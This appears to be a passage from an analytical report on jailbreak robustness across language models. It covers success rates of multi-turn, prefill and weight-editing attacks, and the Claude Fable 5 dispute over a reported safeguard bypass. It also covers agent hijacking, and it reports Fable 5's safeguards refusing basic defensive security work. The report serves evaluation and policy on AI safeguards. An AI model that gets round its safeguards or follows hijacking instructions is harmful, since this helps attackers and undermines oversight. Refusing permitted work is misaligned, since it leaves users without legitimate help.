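| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
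| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were almost equally robust on single prompts. But in conversations, Nova 2 Lite was the most robust of all 15 models and Grok was the least.

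Grok's result also depends heavily on whether reasoning is on. Turning it on halved the multi-turn success rate, a much bigger effect than reasoning had in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge. A ranking that includes "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore hard to interpret if the reasoning setting isn't given.

#### What changed besides the number of turns

The two tests differed in more than length, so they do not establish that conversations make Amazon's models safer. Conley and Chang's team chose the single prompts partly for their high success rates, and the two tests cover different mixes of topics. Some of the change in order may therefore come from the requests. A cleaner experiment would use the same harmful requests in both tests and vary only whether the attacker could continue the conversation.

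The multi-turn results are also less precise than 6,986 independent attacks would make them, because the attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation aren't independent. With about 97 independent conversations, a rate near 8% would have a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, so Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance, although its lead over Grok couldn't.

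A real attacker can choose between one prompt and a long conversation, so the higher of a model's two rates shows its weakness better than either rate alone. By this measure Nova 2 Lite drops from first place to tenth, because single prompts work on it about a third of the time. The Claude models do well, with none above 16.2% on either test.

Like Gray Swan, Cisco sells AI security products and benefits when models look vulnerable. The authors recommend that companies test models before deployment and review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. That threshold would have flagged eight of the 15 models. The advice is sensible, but the rule would miss a model that is equally weak in both tests.

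Conley and Chang also used Cisco's success and failure labels without judging the replies again. Their report doesn't explain how Cisco assigned those labels, so the absolute rates are harder to trust than large differences between models.

### Prefill on open-weight models

Prefill gives an attacker more access than a conversation does. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models for FAR.AI. They used 23 prefill strategies, with five variants each, on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated the reply as strong, usable help.

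The table gives the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded. The first two columns allow five tries per request and the last allows 115.

| Model | No prefill | Best single strategy | All strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 90.5% | 100% |
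| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-Next Thinking stayed the most robust and DeepSeek-R1 the least when attackers could use the best single strategy, but the order of the models between them changed. Kimi complied about half as often as GLM without prefill but clearly more often than GLM with it, and GLM rose from fifth place to second when prefill was used.

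The swap between Kimi and GLM is less clear on StrongREJECT, which covers a wider range of harms. The two models were about level without prefill, at 13.4% for Kimi and 12.1% for GLM, and prefill opened a gap in GLM's favour. Prefill weakened Kimi more than GLM on both datasets, but it reversed an earlier lead only on the weapons requests.

When attackers could use every strategy, five of the six models complied with at least 96% of requests. A ranking is then of little use, because someone who wants harmful help can get it from any of the five.

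#### Which prefill, and for which model

The type of prefill matters as much as whether the attacker can use prefill at all. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's results for the type that worked best on it. The best strategy of another type succeeded on only 17.3% of requests. A tester who tried only that type would have ranked GPT-OSS-120B the most robust of the six models under prefill, instead of one of the weaker ones.

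Qwen3-Next Thinking's lead also shrank when the researchers wrote a prefill specifically for it. The attack success rate rose from 32.4% with the best general strategy to 54.8%, and a further change raised it to 83.8%. The model does resist attackers who reuse a general attack, but it is much less robust against those willing to study it. These rates can't be fairly compared with the other models' rates in the table, because most of those models didn't get a tailored attack.

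The researchers counted harmful text in a model's private reasoning even when its final answer was a refusal. This is right for a downloaded model, whose user can read everything it writes, but it would exaggerate the risk from a hosted service that hides the reasoning.

### Defences against changes to the weights

An attacker who has the weights can also alter the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* compared SEAM with other defences meant to make refusals survive such changes. SEAM is designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. TAR, one of the others, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for three benchmarks of harmful requests.

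| Benchmark and defence | No attack | Prefill | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM did better than TAR on every benchmark both without an attack and with a simple prefill, but worse on every benchmark after the attacker edited the weights. Anyone who used ordinary refusal tests to choose between the defences would have picked the one that protected much less against the attacks that matter most for downloadable models.

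The size of the reversal is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives TAR's rate on HarmBench after weight edits as 77%, not 33%. SEAM's 93% is still higher, but the gap is much smaller.

The number of tries can reverse the order even when the type of attack stays the same. On HarmBench, SEAM was more robust than TAR to one preselected edit, which succeeded on 8% of requests against SEAM and 40% against TAR. SEAM was less robust when the attacker could try five edits, with success rates of 90% against SEAM and 56% against TAR.

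TAR also made the model less capable. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 47.4% with TAR, 63.0% with SEAM and 68.0% with neither defence. A developer may not accept that loss, even for stronger refusals.

#### Two attacks with the same access

The ranking of defences can differ between fine-tuning and direct edits, even though both attacks require access to the weights. The paper's own defence, ART, trains a model to keep refusing after edits to its weights. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, fine-tuning succeeded 76.8% of the time against ART and 50.4% against TAR. Direct edits succeeded 65% of the time against ART and 83% against TAR. ART did better than TAR only against the attack it was built for, which is a good reason to test defences with attacks their designers didn't have in mind.

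With both defences together, the model complied with 43% of harmful requests under fine-tuning and 67% under direct edits. The combination protected better than TAR alone against both attacks, but 43% is still too high to justify releasing a model on the basis of its refusals.

TAR's rate is 83% under direct edits and 26% in the earlier table. Both experiments used the same benchmark and underlying model, but their set-ups differed, so their scores can't be compared.

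### The same models with different instructions

Even a change not intended as an attack can make a model easier to jailbreak. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only the system prompt, giving the model one of five personalities. They tested seven older open-weight models with three attacks. One needed only the model's replies, another also used its word probabilities, and the third had full access to the model.

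In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to break than the default prompt did, but no personality was consistently safe or unsafe. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B, while another's fell from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Swings of more than 50 points mean that a ranking made with default prompts may not hold for businesses that add their own instructions. Role prompts that ordinary users had shared online produced similar swings, changing the success rate by −10 to +50 percentage points from a starting rate of 14%.

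The researchers wrote each attack against the default prompt and reused it with the new instructions. An attacker who adapted it to those instructions might do better, so a fall in the success rate is weaker evidence of safety than a rise is of danger. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more stable.

None of these studies tested a current closed model at several levels of access. The prefill, weight-editing and system-prompt experiments all used open-weight models, while AI4I and Cisco tested closed models without prefill or access to the weights. The studies therefore don't show whether the leading closed models would keep their order if attackers could prefill the models' replies or steal their weights.

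#### When more access makes no difference

Sometimes the lowest level of access is enough to jailbreak a model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three jailbreaks that needed different levels of access.

| What the attacker could write | Success rate | Time spent |
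|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Also the system prompt | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Also the start of the reply | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The attack with the least access was the quickest because somebody had already published it for the older DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without changes. The other two took longer because the researchers had to develop them, so their times don't show that extra access makes an attack harder.

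DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect score on direct requests would have tied it with the best closed models in a test without jailbreaks. FAR.AI also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks didn't make its help much less useful.

### Chinese and American models

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, with public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave harmful help in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%.

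CAISI tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, separately. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often hijacking succeeded against either group.

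TechRepublic writes that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. This presumably applies only to the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the others.

| Model | How it ran | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 | Downloaded weights | Refusal training only |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Downloaded weights | Refusal training only |
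| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4 | Presumably hosted services | Refusal training and possibly classifiers |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek and gpt-oss, because neither had safeguards outside the model. If gpt-oss was within the 5% to 12% range, the large gap between it and DeepSeek must come mostly from the models themselves. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 is harder to interpret, because classifiers may have stopped some of the attacks on those two models.

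CAISI's result supports the claim that DeepSeek's refusals were much easier to defeat with public jailbreaks, but not the broader claim that American open-weight models are hard to misuse. In Struppek and colleagues' prefill tests, the best strategy worked on 90.5% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B and 96.1% of those to DeepSeek-R1-0528. The American model is far more robust against someone who only types prompts, but there is little difference between the two against someone who downloads them and prefills their replies.

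In May 2026 CAISI evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and system prompt, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's benchmark scores. It estimated that leading American models were about eight months ahead of China's in capability, but this estimate does not measure robustness.

### Whether open and closed models can share a ranking

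A ranking that includes both open-weight and closed models can compare either what an attacker can obtain from each model or how well each developer has trained its model to refuse. A test designed for one of these comparisons is often misleading when used for the other.

#### What an attacker can obtain

For this purpose, it is fair to test open-weight models without classifiers, as Artificial Analysis does, but the test also has to let attackers use the access they have. Someone who downloads gpt-oss can prefill its responses or edit its weights as well as type public jailbreaks, so a success rate of 5% to 12% greatly understates what that person could get. Testing with those methods would give a more realistic figure. CAISI's prompt test may therefore make the gap between open and closed American models look too small, even though it tested the open model without outer safeguards.

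The models' capabilities matter too. Suppose an attacker can always jailbreak an open-weight model that completes 10% of the steps needed for a serious cyberattack. A closed model completes 60% of the steps, but only one jailbreak attempt in ten succeeds. If failed attempts take little time or money and the developer doesn't close the account, the attacker will prefer the closed model. If each failure risks a ban, the open-weight model may be the better choice.

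#### How well a model refuses

To compare refusal training, testers need to give both models the same safeguards. They can switch off the closed model's classifiers, which requires the developer's help, or put the same classifier around both models. They also need to use the same attacks on both models with the same number of tries.

A comparison can be unfair to open-weight models and still reach a sound conclusion. DeepSeek did badly when CAISI tested it without outer safeguards, but V4-Pro also did badly when Struppek and colleagues attacked it through DeepSeek's own API, with any protections DeepSeek had added. The models and tests differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of hosting, but they make it unlikely that missing classifiers alone explain DeepSeek's poor performance.

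The rank of gpt-oss depends much more on what is measured. It ranks well above DeepSeek at resisting public jailbreaks without outer safeguards, but close to DeepSeek when models are ranked by what an attacker with the weights can get out of them. A table that includes gpt-oss should therefore give it two scores, one for each measure.

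## Claude Fable 5 as described by every kind of source

In June 2026, Anthropic, two government institutes, outside testers and the Trump administration all made claims about Claude Fable 5. The claims seem to contradict one another, and the dispute took the model off the market for more than two weeks. Most of the contradictions come from differences in scope, but a few are disagreements about facts.

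### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The system card describes two-stage cyber safeguards. A probe scanned the model's internal activations in every conversation and passed anything suspicious to a classifier, which helped decide whether to block it. If it was blocked, Opus 4.8 answered instead on most interfaces. Also on June 9, Davies posted on X that AISI had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

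Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that it would normally refuse to look for. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, a source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and asked only that Anthropic take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

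On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

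Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique.

### Who attacked what

The table lists the main tests behind the public claims. All of them concern cybersecurity, although this is only presumed for CAISI. Every row comes from Anthropic's system card and its later posts.

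| Tester | Version and safeguards | Access | Effort | Result | Meaning of "universal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Coding agent and system prompt, but no API | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two for specific tasks | Unblocks most or all cyber tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 before launch | The same | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks | The same |
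| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | Single requests | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful requests answered | Not used |
| AISI | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | Not stated | A few hours, then about two days | A single-turn jailbreak, later extended to some multi-step agent actions | Not defined |
| Amazon | Fable 5 as released | Not stated | Not stated | Several vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit | Not used; Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor |
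| CAISI | Fable 5 with the old and new safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | "Extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words | Not stated |

The first row is easy to misread because participants in the bug bounty attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic didn't mention this in its launch post when it wrote that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* then reported that Fable 5 itself had gone through 1,000 hours of testing.

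The public bounty used Opus 4.8, but it is still relevant evidence about Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 had the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. The private bounty did use Fable 5 but was far smaller. Its 2,000 submissions would take only 20 hours at the public bounty's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, though a submission may take more work than an attempt. Participants in both bounties couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. API customers can do both, so the bounties are less reassuring about them.

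#### Two results for single requests

The unnamed partner and AISI both tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards with single harmful requests, the easiest kind of attack to test, but got different results. The partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could have prepared for, and none produced a harmful answer. AISI's red-teamers developed their own attacks and had a working jailbreak within a few hours. Someone who read only the partner's result would greatly overestimate how well Fable 5 resists a skilled attacker.

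#### "No universal jailbreak"

Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is compatible with AISI's result under Anthropic's definition of the term. A footnote to the launch post, preserved in Anthropic's archived version, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI's jailbreak fell short of that because AISI had not yet got the model to complete long hacking tasks reliably.

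The jailbreak could still have met FAR.AI's 75% threshold, which doesn't require success on long tasks, but AISI didn't publish the share of questions on which the jailbreak worked. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with its own prepared attacks and found no universal jailbreak, and the best automated attack in *A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) succeeded on 6.1% of requests. Neither result rules out a jailbreak that an expert develops by hand.

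In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that nobody had disclosed even a "concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result". That seems too strong as written, because three days earlier Anthropic had published AISI's account of a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about exploiting vulnerabilities and sometimes to take several malicious steps as an agent. Anthropic may have meant only reports it received after launch, or only help that weaker models couldn't give.

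### "Substantially more effective"

In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that tests showed that Fable 5's safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". Anthropic has good evidence for this claim as it applies to older Claude models. In an internal test, an automated attacker based on Opus 4.7 had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete short cyber tasks, and it could rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

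The evidence comparing Fable 5 with other companies' models is much thinner. The unnamed partner ranked Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust it had tested, but the only other models Anthropic names when describing this result are its own Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. AISI has tested other companies' models, but it warned that its work on Fable 5 was interim and required new methods, so the time it took did not measure relative robustness and could not be compared with its other tests. Anthropic would have made a safer claim by writing "more effective than our previous models".

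Fable 5 also got some of its robustness from its safety margin, which blocked harmless work too. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes people who never ask about security. CyberScoop describes security workers complaining on launch day that the model wouldn't help with basic defensive tasks. A false-alarm rate for security work alone would have been more useful to them.

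The safeguards could take a while to act even when nobody tried to evade them. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. The delay doesn't mean that Fable 5 made dangerous progress in those turns, and Anthropic says the classifiers prevented any progress on its cyber evaluations.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable. AISI's partial success after two or three days doesn't contradict that prediction, though it suggests the margin was small.

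### Whether Amazon found a jailbreak

Anthropic's main reply to the government was that other models could find the same flaws. It later tested this and reported, in its account of the model's return, that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

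This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not very dangerous, because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking Fable 5 for something that a cheaper model does on request. But if the safeguards were supposed to block those outputs, they failed, regardless of how dangerous the outputs were.

Anthropic showed third-party research on the bypass to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the outputs were harmless. According to CyberScoop, Fable 5 initially refused to review code with known vulnerabilities, and the researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts that tested patches. Moussouris argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that this was "not a guardrail bypass".

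Moussouris is right about the value of the work, but the researchers got help that the safeguards had at first blocked. That makes this a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the safeguards should have allowed the request. Anthropic itself calls it a "reported bypass" and says the technique reached a behaviour inside the safety margin.

The exploit demonstration fits that description less well. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The safety margin largely overlaps with a separate, low-risk category. If the demonstration counts as exploit development, the technique went beyond the safety margin once, although Haiku 4.5 could also produce the result.

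#### The disagreement that a test could settle

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. These claims about the same safeguards conflict, unless the official was describing a technique Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

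The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were easy enough for weaker models, so they don't show whether the technique would also work on harder tasks or whether the classifiers would stop it as soon as the work became more dangerous.

A better test would use tasks on which the underlying models differ. In an evaluation of Firefox exploits, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If testers applied Amazon's technique to Fable 5 on those tasks, a success rate near 88% would support the official, and a rate of zero would support Anthropic. The testers would have to turn off the fallback to Opus 4.8, since even professional evaluators had trouble telling which model had answered, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

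#### The boundary moved

Anthropic soon allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. Its July card for Opus 5 says the model's safeguards match Fable 5's, except that Anthropic now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic made the same change with Fable 5.1 in September, so a tester who repeated the vulnerability search on that model might succeed without any jailbreak. The change makes the newer model more useful to defenders, but a lower count of jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily show stronger safeguards.

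### The government's case

The government had reasonable grounds for concern. If a bypass turned Fable 5 into Mythos 5, every Fable 5 customer potentially had access to a very capable hacking tool. Officials also had to decide before anyone outside the government and the companies involved could check the report, which CNAS says they attributed to a "highly credible trusted partner".

Some of the best public evidence for their concern is in Anthropic's own system card. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, used a jailbreak to exploit a Firefox vulnerability with Opus 4.8, despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The company needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch version of the safeguards, and the attack didn't unblock cyber tasks in general. The same jailbreak, if it worked on Fable 5, could have given an attacker help from a more capable model.

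But the government never published evidence for the much stronger claim that the model's full abilities were open. Lutnick's letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review notes that the government didn't release the letter, and that it became public only when Bloomberg published it on June 16. Just Security points out that Commerce has fairly regularly used private letters like this one to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

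The order also didn't fit the problem very well, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Even if Anthropic had been able to enforce the ban only against foreign users, part of the risk would have remained. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, noting that OpenAI's Daybreak had similar abilities and faced no such order. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the rules didn't require one.

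The decision to lift the controls is weak evidence about robustness. Lutnick based it on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. The evaluation may have covered jailbreaks, but Commerce published no test of the safeguards before or after the change.

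#### CAISI's verdict in Anthropic's words

The closest thing to a government test result is Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* then reported that CAISI itself had described the safeguards in those words, which goes further than Anthropic's statement.

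CAISI has apparently not published its results. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its model evaluations. That may be why Anthropic's summary is the only account available. The summary omits how long CAISI tested, what access it had and whether it found any jailbreaks.

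If Anthropic's summary is accurate, experts at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, thought highly of the old safeguards that had prompted the department's order. That is awkward for the department, but the experts could still have agreed that Amazon's technique got past the safeguards, since strong safeguards can have a weakness.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Like OpenAI's result after it repaired the jailbreak it had tried on CyberGym, the figure covers only one known technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether its testers varied the technique to get around the classifier.

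A 1% failure rate could still matter when an attacker can keep trying, but Anthropic says the replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help one. If that's true, the remaining failures are much less worrying than they would seem from the percentage alone.

The fix also made Fable 5 block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. It seems a large drawback for a fix that blocks behaviour Anthropic considered low-risk, though the company had an obvious reason to accept it while the model was offline.

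The safeguards have changed again since then. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that makes the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four axes:

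- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't fix it soon.

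Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability. A jailbreak that helped someone discover it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

On this scale, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. That score is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond. But a technique that defeated every safeguard would get the same score if it had been demonstrated only on easy tasks. Assessors should therefore try a new jailbreak on harder tasks before they score its capability gain as zero.

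The choice of baseline can also hide a capability gain. Suppose two rival models have the same dangerous ability and someone jailbreaks both in the same week. If each developer counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can report no gain, even though attackers have gained a great deal. The framework would be harder to abuse if its baseline included only what existing tools provide without a jailbreak.

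#### CNAS's alternative

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The two proposals overlap, but CNAS has a separate axis for how long a jailbreak keeps working.

| What the axis measures | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long agentic task | No separate axis | Depth |
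| How much skill an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A measure of depth would have helped describe AISI's work on Fable 5, which went from single answers to some multi-step actions in about two days. A jailbreak that worked for both hacking and biological weapons would also rate higher on CNAS's universality axis than one that worked only for hacking, whereas CJS covers only cybersecurity.

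The bigger difference is who grades the jailbreak. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process in which officials reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match their response to the risk. With such a process, officials could have tested Anthropic's claim about weaker models in June, before Commerce acted. Under CJS, a developer can grade a jailbreak of its own product and has a commercial reason to grade it low.

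#### What has become of the proposals

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcomed CJS in August and urged other developers to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity. But they objected to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models and proposed that an independent organisation do it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

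They were more positive about Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay submitters, and in August Anthropic had no equally open channel for biological or chemical jailbreaks.

CNAS's axes have had less visible effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list CNAS among the groups with proposals similar to theirs, but the government has apparently not adopted CNAS's axes or process. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. If officials also published their assessments, that would cover part of what CNAS wanted.

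In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This seems to use the CJS scale's terms. If so, the claim covers only jailbreaks rated CJS-4, and it would still be true if Anthropic had found several at CJS-3, which the scale classes as high severity.

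## What disclosure would make comparisons honest

Several organisations have proposed standards for reporting safety tests, and a few laws now require developers to publish some of what they find. Together, these standards and laws cover most of what a reader would need to compare how well models resist jailbreaks, though none was designed mainly for that purpose.

### The UK institute's principles and example safety case

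UK AISI published its principles for safeguard evaluation in February 2025. Developers who follow them take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and who might try to get past them.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Document the evidence that they work well enough.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or check the developer's own. It would also like developers to publish their final justification, with redactions if necessary.

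Disclosure rules should require developers to describe their safeguards, because some have not. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay comparing several developers' disclosures, criticises a Google DeepMind report for not mentioning that classifiers block harmful outputs. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" against chemical and biological weapons, without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also claimed that its models, even without the filters, answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. Those figures cover only the models, so a customer can't use them to judge how robust the whole product is.

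Anthropic did better on the first step when Fable 5 returned to the market, publishing a detailed list of the cyber harms that the model's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. A tester can use such a list to tell a jailbreak from a reply that the developer meant to allow.

The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could decide. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

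In their example, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid red-teamers try to get as many answered as they can. The developer plots the number of answers each red-teamer gets against the time spent evading safeguards. It grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. The resulting curve is more informative than the time to the first universal jailbreak. For example, it would show if a red-teamer got ten answers in the first hour and then none for a week.

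The developer then works out how much the safeguards would delay an attacker. Let *r* be the number of answers the attacker needs, *Q* the number of requests the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the extra days spent evading them. The model assumes that

p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*),

where p_post and p_pre are the attacker's chances of success with and without safeguards after a given number of days. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and would make five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 12 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker is only as likely to succeed after 52 days as after 12 days without them.

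Whether a delay of 40 days is enough depends on how many people would keep trying for that long. Experts therefore estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do. The developer uses these estimates to calculate the expected harm with the AI available, then subtracts the expected harm without it.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also find the argument difficult to make for harms where a few answers are enough to cause serious damage. For ranking models, the red-teamers' curves are more useful than the final risk estimate, because two developers with identical curves could still report different risks if their experts disagreed about how patient attackers are.

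The conditions behind the safety case are also useful for comparisons. The safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in the released product. The red-teamers must be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and be paid well if they succeed. They shouldn't own shares in the developer, because that would give them a reason to fail.

### Reporting standards

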